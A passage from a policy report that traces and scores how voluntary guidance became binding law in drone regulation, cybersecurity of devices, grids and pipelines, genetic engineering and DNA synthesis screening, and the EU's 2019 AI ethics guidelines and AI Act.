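Part 107 normally requires the operator to see the drone, which rules out most deliveries and long pipeline inspections. Companies that want to fly farther need a waiver or the kind of certificate that small airlines hold. In 2024 Congress ordered the FAA to propose a general rule for these flights within four months and to finish it within 16 months of the proposal.

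The FAA published the proposal, Part 108, on August 7, 2025, about eleven months late. According to *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025), it would let drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds, including cargo, fly beyond the operator's sight at heights of up to 400 feet. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet industry standards the FAA has accepted, and would not need a traditional airworthiness certificate.

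The most disputed part of the proposal would sometimes require aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically to yield to drones. Many small private aircraft do not broadcast their position, so a drone's systems may not detect them. The exceptions include aircraft landing at or taking off from airports, and flights in busy controlled airspace or over the most crowded areas. If the final rule keeps this provision, it will partly reverse one of the circular's oldest pieces of advice, though for a kind of flight the circular never covered.

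In January 2026 the FAA reopened comments on right of way and on the devices that make aircraft electronically visible (FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*). A later report from Congress's audit office found gaps in the agency's plans for preventing collisions between drones and manned aircraft. The final text of the rule went to the White House for review on July 10. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on December 3 that it was still under review, four days before the December 7 deadline.

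### Europe's three categories

In March 2015 the European Aviation Safety Agency, the EU's aviation regulator, published a concept for regulating drones according to the risk of each flight. At the time EU law left drones under 150 kilograms to the member states, so the agency was describing a system it had no power to impose. The concept had three categories:

- *Open*, for low-risk flights. People could fly without authorization if they kept the drone in sight, stayed below 150 meters, and avoided crowds and airports.
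- *Specific*, for riskier flights. The operator would assess the risks and get authorization from a national authority.
- *Certified*, for flights about as risky as manned aviation, with similar requirements for the aircraft, the operator and the pilot.

In July 2018 the EU extended its authority to drones of every size. The European Commission adopted two regulations in 2019, one on the drones and one on their operation. They keep the three categories, their names, and the basic way of dividing flights among them. The rules for the open category became stricter. Drones may fly no higher than 120 meters (about 394 feet), most operators must register, and many pilots must pass an online test. The operating rules were due to apply from July 2020, but the Commission postponed them to the end of that year because of the pandemic.

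The European concept became law in four years, partly because the agency wrote it as a plan for legislation. The FAA wrote its circular to avoid the need for rules, and its height limit took 37 years to become law. The European concept is also an easier test of prediction, because it described what regulators intended to do, while the circular only told hobbyists how to behave.

### Scores

| Document | Score | Lag | Basis |
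|---|---|---|---|
| US model aircraft circular, 1981 | Codified | 37 years | The 2018 act |
| US policy notice, 2007 | Reversed | – | Part 107 removed the certificate requirement for small commercial drones in 2016 |
| EU risk categories, 2015 | Codified, rolled back | 4 years | The 2019 regulations, delayed by six months |
| US drone privacy practices, 2016 | Persisted | – | No federal rule contains them |

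The lag for the circular ends in 2018 because the 2018 act was the first to bind hobbyists in general, the circular's audience. Ending it with Part 107, which imposed the same height limit on commercial operators, would give 35 years. Starting from the 1972 notice and ending in 2018 would give 46. The score also depends on reading the circular as safety advice. Kavanaugh described the 2012 statute as codifying the FAA's "longstanding hands-off approach". If the circular is read as a promise of that approach, the approach became law in 2012 and ended in 2018.

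The 2007 notice is the hardest to score. It mainly required companies to get airworthiness certificates, a rule the FAA later dropped for small drones. A company relying on that policy would have expected drones to remain as hard to license as airplanes. But the notice's last paragraph mentioned the category that replaced the requirement, so a company that read the whole notice would have had a fair idea of Part 107 nine years early.

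The "rolled back" mark makes the European delay look more serious than it was, because the Commission changed the starting date but kept the rules. The later versions of the circular, which explain existing statutes, and the Part 108 proposal have no score.

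## Cybersecurity of consumer devices, power grids and pipelines

Governments made some cybersecurity guidance binding as planned and some in response to a serious incident. The British government published a voluntary code for internet-connected home devices in 2018, announced seven months later that it planned to make parts of it compulsory, and did so in 2023. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security, kept its guidelines voluntary for ten years, then issued a binding order three weeks after a ransomware attack shut down the country's largest fuel pipeline. That attack was a trigger event, meaning an accident, attack or scandal that puts a binding rule on the political agenda.

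### Home devices in the United Kingdom

In October 2016 attackers flooded a US internet company with traffic and made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach for hours. They used Mirai, a program that had taken over home cameras and routers by trying common factory passwords. The British government began reviewing the security of such devices that December. The review led to the UK Government's *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security* (2018), which has 13 guidelines, mainly for makers of products such as smart speakers, baby monitors and washing machines. ("IoT" stands for the internet of things, the usual name for everyday objects that connect to the internet.)

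The government put the guidelines on passwords, security flaws and software updates first because it expected them to bring the largest short-term benefits. These are the three that later became law, each only in part.

| Guideline in the 2018 code | Binding since April 2024 | Still voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| No default passwords | Each device has its own password, which must be hard to guess, or the user sets one | The rule does not cover a device still in its factory state |
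| A policy for reports of security flaws | Publish a contact, and say when people who report a flaw will hear back | Fixing the flaws promptly |
| Keep software updated | Publish the minimum period for security updates, and never shorten it | Making the device updatable, and any particular length of support |

The other ten guidelines include encrypting sensitive data, closing unused network connections, checking software for tampering and making personal data easy to delete. The one on protecting personal data mostly restated duties that data protection law already imposed.

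In its *Consultation on the Government's regulatory proposals regarding consumer Internet of Things (IoT)* (2019), the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), the ministry in charge, explained why it chose only three of the 13 guidelines. It said that enforcing all 13 would put a heavy burden on manufacturers, especially small ones, and might dampen innovation. It added that the three were easier to test, since "products either meet these requirements or they do not", and would protect people from attacks like Mirai. Testability also helped automatic braking become law in the United States while a standard for self-driving cars stalled.

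DCMS at first preferred the industry to regulate itself. In its *Government response to the Regulatory proposals for consumer Internet of Things (IoT)* (2020), it concluded that the voluntary approach was not enough. Its main evidence was a review of 331 manufacturers, over 90% of which lacked an adequate system for handling reports of flaws. But the review dates from 2018, and the final code was not published until October of that year, so the figure mostly describes the market before the code could have had much effect. The government's decision to legislate doesn't seem to have been based on a fair trial of the voluntary code.

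Meanwhile the guidelines were becoming an international standard. ETSI, a European standards organization independent of the EU, published a technical specification based on the code in February 2019. ETSI (2020) announced a full European standard, EN 303 645, with 13 provisions for the security of connected consumer devices. DCMS said in its *Government response to the call for views on consumer connected product* (2021) that the time had come to start enforcing the standards now that countries had accepted them internationally.

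The UK Parliament's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022* gave a minister the power to set security requirements. The minister did so in the UK Government's *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023), regulations that took effect on April 29, 2024. A manufacturer can comply by meeting the matching provisions of the European standard, so the code's content went from a government document to a standards body and then into law. The regulations exempt laptops, desktop computers and most tablets without a cellular connection, because DCMS thought their makers would find compliance unusually difficult.

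In 2019 the government preferred to ban shops from selling any device without a security label, and products that fell short would have carried a negative label. Some respondents objected that retailers would refuse to stock products with negative labels, and others said a printed label would become outdated as new threats emerged. The regulations instead require a statement of compliance to accompany each product.

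In its 2019 consultation, DCMS promised to add further guidelines to the binding rules "in small steps", and it repeated the promise in 2020. One respondent had warned of a race to the bottom if companies followed only the first three guidelines. The government amended the regulations in 2025, but the changes mainly let makers rely on Japanese and Singaporean security labels and exempted road vehicles. More than two years after the rules took effect, the government has not made any more of the guidelines binding. Companies that sell in Europe may have to meet much of the rest of the code anyway. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, requires makers of most connected products to build in security and supply updates, normally for at least five years. The main deadline is December 2027.

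Devices sold only to businesses are still at the voluntary stage. In 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had taken over this policy area, proposed a separate code for them with 11 principles. In April 2026 DSIT's *Government response to the call for views on enterprise connected device security* reported that 78% of respondents to the question wanted legislation. A quarter of the organizations that responded were cybersecurity providers, which would gain business from new rules, so the sample was not neutral. DSIT promised to assess options for regulation and asked manufacturers to follow the existing principles in the meantime. It has issued similar voluntary codes for software, app stores and AI.

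### The North American power grid

Electricity companies in the United States followed voluntary reliability standards for almost forty years before the standards became compulsory after a blackout. In November 1965, an earlier blackout cut off power to about 30 million people in the northeastern states and Ontario. Congress considered a law to put grid reliability under federal control, but the industry set up its own council in 1968, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The council set standards on matters such as how much spare generating capacity to keep ready, but companies could break them without penalty.

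This arrangement suited an industry of regional monopolies that had little reason to compete. It became harder to sustain in the 1990s, when wholesale electricity markets opened to competition and a company could save money by neglecting its share of the work. After two large blackouts in the western states in 1996, NERC itself began asking for enforceable standards. The Senate passed a bill in 2000, but it did not become law.

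On August 14, 2003, three high-voltage lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees and shut off. A software fault had disabled the alarms in the local company's control room, so the operators did not realize how serious the problem was. The failure spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A task force from the two countries found several violations of the voluntary standards. Its first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties.

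Congress took two more years to act, even though the text was largely ready, because the reliability provisions were part of a larger energy bill. That bill stalled in the Senate in November 2003 over an unrelated dispute about legal liability for a gasoline additive. Congress passed the provisions in July 2005, and President Bush signed them into law that August. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity, then chose NERC to write and enforce the standards under its supervision. In March 2007 the commission approved 83 standards, which became binding that June. Companies now faced fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

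The binding standards closely followed the voluntary ones because NERC wrote both. It spent the years after the blackout turning its old operating policies into standards that regulators could enforce.

The law's definition of a reliability standard also covered cybersecurity. NERC had adopted a temporary voluntary cybersecurity standard in the same month as the blackout, and in January 2008 the commission approved eight permanent, binding ones. Power companies came under binding cybersecurity rules earlier than most American industries partly because of a blackout that trees had helped cause. Investigators had found no evidence that a deliberate attack caused it.

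### The NIST Cybersecurity Framework

For most other private infrastructure, the US government has relied on a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards but does not regulate companies. In 2012 the Senate twice blocked a general cybersecurity bill. President Obama responded in February 2013 with an executive order that told NIST to write the framework, and NIST published the first version a year later. It groups security work under five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Companies can use these to compare their current practices with their goals, but NIST does not prescribe particular products or settings.

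Liu compares the framework with the failed Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights and describes how the framework became compulsory for federal agencies. A 2002 law had already made each agency responsible for its information security, put a chief information officer in charge and required annual audits by an inspector general. In 2016 officials reorganized the audit criteria around the framework's five functions, without any new law. In May 2017 President Trump ordered agencies to use the framework and gave them 90 days to report on how they were managing their risks. The White House budget office could question or cut the technology budgets of agencies that did badly. Because agencies already had the staff and the audits, the change required relatively few new resources.

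The framework scores "partly codified" here because the executive order had a statute behind it. The 2002 law requires agency heads to protect their systems and follow the government's security policies. Whether the order counts as a binding rule is debatable, since a president can cancel it with a signature and nobody can sue an agency for ignoring the framework. A stricter reader would call the order an internal instruction and score the framework "persisted".

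Private companies have no general duty to use the NIST framework. Congress kept it voluntary in a December 2014 law that confirmed NIST's role. Liu argues that government contracts spread the framework to the private sector, though the Defense Department's main cybersecurity clause for contractors relies on a different NIST publication. According to Thierer's *Soft Law in U.S. ICT Sectors* (2020), some insurers have also encouraged use of the framework by offering lower premiums.

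Several states, starting with Ohio in 2018, have given the framework legal effect without making anyone follow it. A company sued over a data breach can defend itself by showing that its security program followed a recognized standard such as the framework. Connecticut, Utah and Iowa have similar laws. A company that ignores the framework breaks no law in these states but loses the defense. As state laws, they do not affect the federal score, but they show that a legislature can reward compliance with guidance without punishing the lack of it. (American websites had the opposite problem with privacy, since promising to follow good practice exposed them to lawsuits.)

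In a fall 2020 article, Thierer expected soft law to become predominant in cybersecurity in the coming years, barring "catastrophic security incidents" that led to rapid legislation or sweeping regulation. Such an incident occurred in spring 2021.

### Pipelines

When Congress created TSA in 2001, it made the agency responsible for the security of all transportation, including pipelines, and let it issue emergency security directives without public comment. TSA chose to issue voluntary guidelines for pipelines instead. The 2011 edition dealt mostly with physical security, such as fences and guards, and had a short section on computers. In 2018 TSA expanded that section and organized it around the five functions of the NIST framework. TSA had few people to check whether operators followed the guidelines. In 2014, for example, its pipeline security branch had one full-time employee.

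On May 7, 2021, Colonial Pipeline discovered that criminals had encrypted some of its computer systems and were demanding a ransom. The company, which carried nearly half the fuel used on the East Coast, shut its pipeline down for five days because it feared the attack might spread to the equipment that runs the pipeline. Drivers emptied gas stations across the Southeast. The attackers had entered through an old remote-access account that required only a password. TSA had offered Colonial a voluntary cybersecurity review, but it had not taken place.

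TSA announced its first directive on May 27. It required about 100 operators of the most critical pipelines to report cyber incidents to the government within 12 hours and appoint a coordinator whom officials could reach at any time. The operators also had to compare their practices with the cybersecurity section of the 2018 guidelines and report any gaps within 30 days, but they did not yet have to close those gaps.

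A second directive, in July, required specific protections against ransomware, a recovery plan and a review of the operator's network design. Operators complained that some measures suited office computers better than industrial equipment, where an update can interrupt the flow of fuel. In July 2022 TSA replaced many of the fixed measures with required outcomes, such as keeping industrial systems running when an attacker gets into the office network, and let each operator propose how to achieve them. By then it had also extended the reporting deadline to 24 hours.

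The directives expire after a year unless TSA renews them, as it did in the following years. To make the requirements permanent, the agency published a proposed rule in November 2024 that covered railroads as well as pipelines. The comment period closed in February 2025, two weeks after a change of administration, so the decision passed to new leadership, as it did with the self-driving car proposals of 2020 and 2025. Until a final rule takes effect, the pipeline requirements depend on the renewals. The outcome doesn't affect the guidelines' score, because the directives were already binding.

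TSA responded quickly in large part because it already had the power to bind pipeline operators, which it had held for almost twenty years without using it for cybersecurity. After the 2003 blackout, by contrast, nobody in the federal government could order power companies to follow NERC's standards, and the first binding ones took more than three and a half years. Because TSA already had this power, the guidelines gave little sign that binding rules were coming. A pipeline company watching for a bill in Congress or a proposed regulation would have seen nothing before May 2021.

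### The European Union

Until 2013 the EU dealt with cybersecurity mostly through non-binding documents. The main exception was a regulation that set up a small cybersecurity agency. In their conference paper on the transformations of law, Saurugger and Terpan give several causes for the move to binding rules, including a series of attacks on Estonia in April 2007. The attackers targeted the websites of the parliament, banks and newspapers after a dispute with Russia over the relocation of war graves. Other European governments reported intrusions that year.

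The EU first responded with more guidance. In March 2009 the European Commission published a communication on protecting Europe from large-scale cyberattacks, and the Council endorsed its approach. Member states acted unevenly. Most already had a computer emergency response team, but only a few had a national cybersecurity strategy. Ten had also failed to put a 2005 decision on attacks against computer systems into national law, and the EU had little power to enforce that decision. The EU replaced it with a directive in 2013.

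The larger step, the network and information security directive of July 2016, required every member state to adopt a strategy and maintain a response team. Operators of essential services, such as energy, transport and health care, had to manage their security risks and report serious incidents. Saurugger and Terpan credit the Commission and France with building support, while Germany, wary of giving EU institutions too much control, tried to slow the process without blocking it.

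They conclude that the 2007 attacks influenced the directive only indirectly, which seems right given the nine years between them. They also cite an Estonian research center's view that the WannaCry ransomware attack was the trigger for Europe as a whole. But WannaCry struck in May 2017, ten months after the EU adopted the directive, so it can only have influenced later laws.

### Planned and triggered rules

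The planned conversions to binding rules took three years for the NIST framework and five for the British device code. The American grid standards became binding after 39 years and the pipeline guidelines after 10, in both cases following trigger events. One would expect guidance to become binding sooner when a government intends to convert it, and four cases are too few to give a typical lag for either kind.

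The time from the event to the binding rule varied even more. It was three weeks for pipelines, more than three and a half years for the grid, and nine years for the EU, if the attacks on Estonia count as the event. The British code complicates the distinction because an attack, Mirai, prompted that guidance too. The government then followed its own timetable and adopted a binding rule seven years after the attack. The plan also gave manufacturers far more warning than pipeline operators had, since manufacturers knew the three likely requirements in May 2019, almost five years before the rules took effect.

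Attacks do not always lead to binding rules. Mirai did more damage in the United States than in Britain, but the law Congress passed in November 2020 covered only the connected devices that federal agencies buy or use. A list of rules that followed accidents omits the accidents that led to no rule, so it overstates how often accidents lead to rules.

### Scores

| Document | Score | Lag | What set the timing | Basis |
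|---|---|---|---|---|
| US grid reliability standards, from 1968 | Codified | 39 years | The 2003 blackout | The 83 standards approved in 2007 |
| US grid cybersecurity standard, 2003 | Codified | 4 years | The law passed after the blackout | The eight standards approved in 2008 |
| EU communication on cyberattacks, 2009 | Codified | 7 years | Commission plans, after the 2007 attacks | The 2016 directive |
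| US pipeline guidelines, 2011 | Partly codified | 10 years | The 2021 attack | TSA directives, for cybersecurity on critical pipelines |
| US pipeline guidelines, 2018 | Partly codified | 3 years | The 2021 attack | The same directives |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework, 2014 | Partly codified | 3 years | Administrative planning | The 2017 order, for federal agencies only |
| UK device code, 2018 | Partly codified | 5 years | An announced plan | Three of 13 guidelines, in the 2023 regulations |
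| UK principles for business devices, proposed as a code in 2025 | Persisted | – | – | The government is still assessing regulation |

The lag for the UK code ends with the 2023 regulations because the 2022 Act only gave a minister the power to write them. Counting to the Act would shorten the lag to four years. Similarly, the grid's lag ends in 2007 because the 2005 law left the standards to a later decision.

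NERC's standards only loosely fit the definition of guidance because a private council wrote them. Federal officials had pressed the industry to create such a body after the 1965 blackout, and Congress later built its law around it, but a count limited to government documents would exclude both grid entries. The two pipeline editions became binding through the same directives, so they count as one success. TSA's 2022 changes made the directives more flexible but kept their main subjects, so the guidelines are not marked "rolled back." A strict reader would have some reason to add that mark because of the longer reporting deadline.

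## Genetic engineering

In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal government's main funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on the subject over the next two years, but none became law. The guidelines are still in use fifty years later, but they bind only institutions that take federal money. Genetic engineering has had no event like the 2003 blackout or the Colonial Pipeline attack to make lawmakers consider a law again.

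### From Asilomar to the NIH guidelines

By 1973 biologists could cut a piece of DNA from one organism and insert it into another, usually *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 eleven prominent researchers asked colleagues everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments and asked NIH to write guidelines.

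In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide what should follow the pause. According to Time's *Doomsday*, they voted to keep the ban on the most worrying experiments and to press NIH to set safety levels for the rest. They also asked for "biological containment", which means using bacteria too weakened to survive outside the laboratory.

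Senator Edward Kennedy objected that the participants were making public policy and "making it in private", according to *Germ Line Gene Editing* by Spivak, Cohen and Adashi. His 1975 bill to set up a commission on scientific breakthroughs failed.

NIH turned the Asilomar proposals into detailed requirements:

- four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice (P1) to sealed rooms with airlocks (P4)
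- three levels of biological containment, with weaker bacteria for riskier experiments
- a ban on six kinds of experiment, including any deliberate release into the environment
- a committee at each institution to check that its laboratories were suitable

NIH chose guidelines over regulations partly because it could revise them faster as evidence came in.

### Public money and private laboratories

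At first the guidelines bound only research that NIH funded. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), a committee of federal agencies then persuaded its members to adopt them and to require the researchers they funded to comply. The guidelines were not law, but an agency could enforce them against anyone it funded.

According to *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*, no statute allowed the government to make drug companies and other privately funded institutions follow the guidelines. In early 1977 the Patent and Trademark Office instead offered faster processing of patent applications to inventors who followed the guidelines, but the government soon suspended the offer. In March 1977 the committee of agencies recommended legislation.

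### The bills of 1977 and 1978

Kennedy's new bill was the strictest of the main proposals. It would have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day for each violation (Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*). In the House, Paul Rogers proposed a milder two-year measure that would have extended the appropriate NIH safety requirements to all public and private work (Zimmerman's *The Recombinant DNA Act*).

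Fears were already easing. In June 1977, specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not be made to cause epidemics. That October, one of the scientists who had raised the alarm in 1974 wrote that three years of experience had changed their assessment of the risks. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, found it ironic that the legislation was advancing just as some of those who had first called for caution were concluding that the research could be done safely. Those scientists were working to prevent the strictest provisions, especially Kennedy's.

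Universities also lobbied for preemption of stricter local rules, an issue that later divided Congress on self-driving cars and privacy. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported that Harvard withdrew its support from the Rogers bill when an amendment weakened the language on federal standards. Harley Staggers, chairman of the full House committee, then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a new bill.

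Kennedy dropped his own bill in September 1977. A House committee approved a version of the Rogers bill in March 1978, but the full House never voted on it.

Two other common explanations for the bills' failure fit the timing less well. One is that companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, which made a law seem unnecessary. During the debate, companies promised to comply, but NIH did not set up a formal scheme for them to register their work until 1980. The other is that NIH relaxed the containment levels. It proposed the changes in September 1977 but adopted them in December 1978, after the bills had stalled. Voluntary compliance and looser containment therefore better explain why nobody revived the bills than why they failed.

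By the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions. In 1981 two members of NIH's advisory committee proposed making the guidelines voluntary even for grant holders. The committee rejected the proposal in 1982, so compliance remained a condition of NIH funding.

Federal regulators later used older statutes to control some products of genetic engineering. Since 1987, for example, the Department of Agriculture has required permits for field trials of many engineered plants. There is still no general federal statute governing laboratory work.

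### Cambridge, Britain and the European Community

In 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, Alfred Vellucci, tried to stop recombinant DNA research at Harvard. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology paused their experiments at P3, the second-highest containment level, while a board of local citizens studied the question. In February 1977 the city council let the work resume under an ordinance only slightly stricter than the NIH guidelines. Time magazine predicted that a federal law covering industry would follow, but Congress never passed one. The city's ordinance is still in force and also covers companies, so biotechnology firms in Cambridge must by law follow federal guidance that is voluntary for firms in most other American cities.

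In August 1976, a British government working party proposed containment categories and a national advisory group. Two years later, regulations required anyone planning genetic engineering research, in public or private laboratories, to notify the advisory group and the workplace safety regulator before starting. Ministers could act quickly because a 1974 workplace safety statute already let them make such regulations. The American pipeline regulator also had the power to issue binding rules in 2021, whereas NIH has never had that power over private laboratories. Britain made the containment measures themselves compulsory in 1992.

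The European Community adopted non-binding guidance on genetic engineering eight years before it adopted binding rules. The Commission proposed a directive in 1978 but replaced it with a recommendation as fears eased. The Council adopted the recommendation in 1982. It asked member states to require laboratories to notify the authorities of their work. By the late 1980s companies were preparing to sell engineered products, and some countries were writing their own laws, which threatened the common market. In April 1990 the Council adopted two directives, one on work in laboratories and factories and one on releases into the environment. They required member states to regulate private companies as well as universities.

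### NIH's planned replacement

In September 2025, NIH (2025) began an initiative to modernize its oversight of laboratory safety. On August 19, 2026, it published a draft policy on research with biohazards, which will replace the amended 1976 guidelines once it is final. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* gave the public until October 19 to comment, and the policy was still a draft in early December.

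The draft would extend oversight beyond genetic engineering to other biological hazards and reduce paperwork for some low-risk research, according to CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance. It would not turn the guidelines into a general law, because NIH is a funder and cannot regulate laboratories that take no federal money.

### Orders for synthetic DNA

Companies now make DNA to order, and a customer could in principle use it to build a dangerous virus. The United States has relied on guidance here too, asking sellers to check their customers and the sequences they order. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the concern to 2002, when scientists in New York built a working poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

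In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended mandatory common standards for screening and proposed tying federal research funding to the use of compliant sellers. The officials who took up the report in 2007 preferred voluntary guidance, which was easier to update and needed no new regulator. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), HEW's successor, published a draft in 2009 and the final guidance in October 2010. It was voluntary even for researchers with federal grants. A 2015 review found that most sellers complied anyway, but suggested that a funding condition would give them a strong incentive to comply.

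HHS revised the guidance in October 2023, partly because laboratories had begun to buy machines that make DNA on site (Federal Register, 2023). Two weeks later President Biden signed an executive order on artificial intelligence that called for a condition on federal funding. The White House science office set out the condition in April 2024 in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). The announcement encouraged sellers to follow the framework, but researchers with federal life sciences funding would have to buy only from sellers that did. The first stage was to begin on April 26, 2025, and the second in October 2026.

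President Trump revoked the order on artificial intelligence in January 2025. On May 5, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, he ordered the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the May order was also meant to extend screening to research without federal funding.

The replacement came on November 5, 2026, fifteen months late. Under the new national policy, recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and DNA-making machines only from certified suppliers. A violator can lose funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution (*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological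 threats). The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and will then also replace the relevant parts of the 2023 guidance (CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*).

The policy encourages screening of every order but requires nothing of privately funded buyers. Covering them would take a statute, and Congress had three relevant bills in late 2026:

| Bill | What it would do | Position |
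|---|---|---|
| S. 3741 | Require the Commerce Department to write binding screening rules | In a Senate committee since January 2026 |
| H.R. 10197 | Improve the security of DNA synthesis across the market | In a House committee since August 2026 |
| H.R. 3029 | Support voluntary technical standards | Passed the House and went to the Senate in July 2026 |

Of the three bills, only the non-binding one has passed either chamber. The House Science Committee, on which its sponsors sit, describes it as strengthening security "without regulation" (*H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*). All three will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027.

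Unlike in 1977, much of the industry now wants a law. In June 2026 leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). A firm that already screens has a commercial reason to support a rule that imposes the same cost on its competitors. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, consider this support unusual but warn that deadlock in Congress can stop even bipartisan bills.

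California may have acted first. A bill tracker's copy of the California Legislature's *AB 1864* (2026) records the governor's approval on September 30, 2026. As amended in May, the bill prohibited companies from selling synthetic DNA or DNA-making machines in the state unless they followed the federal framework, and set civil penalties of up to $1,000. It also recognized only the September 2024 version of the framework (California State Assembly's *AB 1864* (2026)). If the final text kept that clause, California has made a federal document binding just as the federal government replaced it.

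### Funding conditions

A funding condition is a term that a recipient accepts in exchange for public money. It falls between guidance and a binding rule in strength, because a university that ignores it can lose its grants, but anyone can avoid it by declining the money.

The policy's reach depends on how many people take federal funding. An institution with NIH funding for genetic engineering must apply the NIH guidelines to all its work in the field, including privately funded projects. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal funding. If so, most sellers have a reason to comply even though the policy places no direct duty on them. Sellers whose customers are all privately funded have little reason to comply.

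Agencies can also adopt and change funding conditions quickly. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts grants from its requirements for public notice and comment, so an agency can adopt a condition without a rulemaking. The White House likewise replaced the 2024 framework without having to repeal a regulation.

This report does not score funding conditions as binding rules, because the NIH guidelines would then have counted as binding from the day they appeared. The 2026 policy comes closest to being a binding rule, since institutions that knowingly claim federal money while breaking its terms may be liable under the False Claims Act, which prohibits defrauding the government. But the legal penalty is for the false claim, and someone who takes no federal money can buy from any seller.

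### Scores

| Document | Score | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| US NIH guidelines, 1976 | Persisted | – | A funding condition, still in use |
| UK working party report, 1976 | Codified | 2 years | The 1978 regulations, and later ones on containment |
| European Community recommendation, 1982 | Codified | 8 years | The 1990 directives |
| US screening guidance, 2010 | Persisted | – | Still guidance, in the revised version of 2023 |
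| US screening guidance, 2023 | Persisted | – | In use until the 2026 policy takes full effect |
| US screening framework, 2024 | Persisted | – | Its main condition continues in the 2026 policy |
| UK screening guidance, 2024 | Persisted | – | No binding rule |
| US national screening policy, 2026 | Persisted | – | One month old |

The Asilomar statement has no score because scientists, not a public body, wrote it. The Cambridge ordinance and the California bill do not affect the federal scores.

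The British lag would be 16 years if measured to when containment became compulsory. The four American screening documents are successive versions of the same advice, so they count as one result. If funding conditions count as binding, the 2010 and 2023 guidance would be scored "partly codified", with lags of 14 years and under one year.

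## The first AI guidelines, 2019 to 2024

The European Union turned much of its 2019 AI guidelines into law within about five years, then postponed the main duties six days before they were due to start. The US government made a small part of its own guidance binding for about a year. California and New York went further by writing into state law a promise that AI companies had first made voluntarily.

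### The seven requirements and the AI Act

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 outside experts to write ethics guidelines for AI. They published a draft that December, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text in April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists seven requirements for AI systems. Organizations then tested a checklist based on these requirements, and the experts published the final self-assessment checklist in July 2020.

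Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in July 2019, while she was a candidate for president of the European Commission. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council adopted it in June 2024.

The Act bans a few practices and sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and others are used for listed purposes, including hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*, an introduction to the Act, describes the main duties of the systems' makers. Those duties cover four of the seven requirements well.

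| Requirement, 2019 | Duty for high-risk systems, 2024 | What stayed voluntary or fell to other laws |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use | Supporting human autonomy in general |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Little |
| Privacy and data governance | Quality controls on data | Privacy, which the GDPR covers |
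| Transparency | Technical documentation, automatic logs, information for the organizations that use the system | Explaining systems that are not high-risk |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in data, accessibility for people with disabilities | Inclusive design and diverse teams |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | Energy efficiency and wider effects on society |
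| Accountability | Quality management, registration in an EU database | Compensation for people harmed |

One transparency duty reaches beyond high-risk systems. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious.

*AIA in-depth #3b*, by ALLAI, a Dutch organization founded by three members of the expert group, compares the guidelines with the Commission's 2021 proposal. It lists human autonomy, privacy, explainability, non-discrimination, and environmental and societal well-being as missing from the proposal. Lawmakers later closed some of these gaps. For example, they gave people affected by decisions in most of the listed high-risk uses a right to an explanation, and they required public bodies to assess how such systems affect fundamental rights. The list also overstates the loss, because European law already protected privacy and banned many kinds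 of discrimination.

Well-being is the requirement that faded from the binding rules. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 95*, officials are to encourage voluntary codes of conduct on environmental impact, inclusive design and other elements of the ethics guidelines. The preamble also restates all seven principles, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 27* calls "non-binding" and recommends as a basis for those codes. The law therefore made part of the 2019 guidance binding and kept the rest as recommendations.

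The experts wrote their requirements for all AI systems, whereas the law's heavy duties do not apply to most products. A company that followed the requirements from 2019 would have known the law's main subjects, but not whether the heavy duties would apply to its own product.

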